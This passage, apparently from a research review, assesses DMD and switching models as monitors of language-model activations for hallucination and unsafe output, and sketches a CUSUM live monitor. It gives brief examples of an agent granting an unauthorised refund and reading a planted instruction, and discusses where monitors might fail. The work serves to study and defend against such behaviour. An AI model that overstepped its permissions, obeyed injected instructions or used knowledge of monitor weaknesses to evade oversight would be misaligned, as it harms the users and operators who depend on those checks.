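None of these monitors uses DMD. The Persistent SAE comes closest, but it learns its coefficients by reconstructing activations rather than by predicting the next activation. The rest are learned sequence models or simple filters. *HD-NDEs* (2025) also models trajectories of hidden states to detect hallucinations. It uses neural differential equations, in which a neural network specifies how fast the state changes.

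Wilson and Akrout tested DMD as a text classifier, using two linear maps to separate factual from hallucinated text, and got widely varying results. On HaluEval, a set of correct and hallucinated summaries, the method had a balanced accuracy of 99.3 percent with embeddings from Llama 3. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing gives 50 percent. On the other two datasets, none of the five embedding models reached 70 percent. The maps may have picked up something specific to HaluEval, such as a difference in style between the two kinds of summary. The results are also somewhat optimistic because Wilson and Akrout report each score at the threshold that maximised it.

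Another test by Wilson and Akrout suggests that part of the signal is static. They fitted the maps to embeddings from one model and applied them to embeddings from another. The two models' coordinates have no fixed relation, so accuracy should have been at chance. It was mostly close to chance but reached 63 percent in one case. Wilson and Akrout suggest that the sizes of the coordinates may follow different patterns in factual and hallucinated text, and a static classifier could detect such a difference without using order.

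For unsafe text, Akrout and colleagues argue that using separate maps for prompts and responses captures interactions between them, such as a harmless question about a lost parcel followed by a polite reply that grants an unauthorised refund. But their score only combines the prediction errors for the prompt and the response, and does not measure whether the response suits the prompt. It could therefore detect the refund only if the embedding of the response already contained information from the prompt.

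Both studies classified finished texts with a separate embedding model. Results were better on longer texts, but comparing long texts with short ones doesn't show how early in a text the method could raise an alarm.

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that some regimes in a switching model could correspond to misaligned reasoning or errors, but they didn't use their model to raise alarms or count false alarms.

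Turning DMD into a live monitor would be straightforward. Let $e_{s,t}$ and $e_{u,t}$ be the prediction errors at token $t$ of a map fitted to safe runs and a map fitted to unsafe ones. If the errors are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the evidence that the run has become unsafe is

$$\frac{\|e_{s,t}\|^2-\|e_{u,t}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This is the log-likelihood ratio, the ideal quantity for CUSUM to add up. A switching model's regime probabilities could provide a similar quantity, as long as they were computed using only the states so far. No published study appears to have run either kind of monitor on a language model's activations and measured its false alarms and detection delay.

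The safe runs in such a test would have to include many ordinary changes of page and task. When the hotel agent moves from one page to the next, its activations may change as abruptly as when it reads a planted instruction, and a map fitted to steady reading would predict both badly. The test should also include a static probe with the same CUSUM rule for comparison, because a nonlinear score for single tokens gave most of the gain in speed in the hallucination study.
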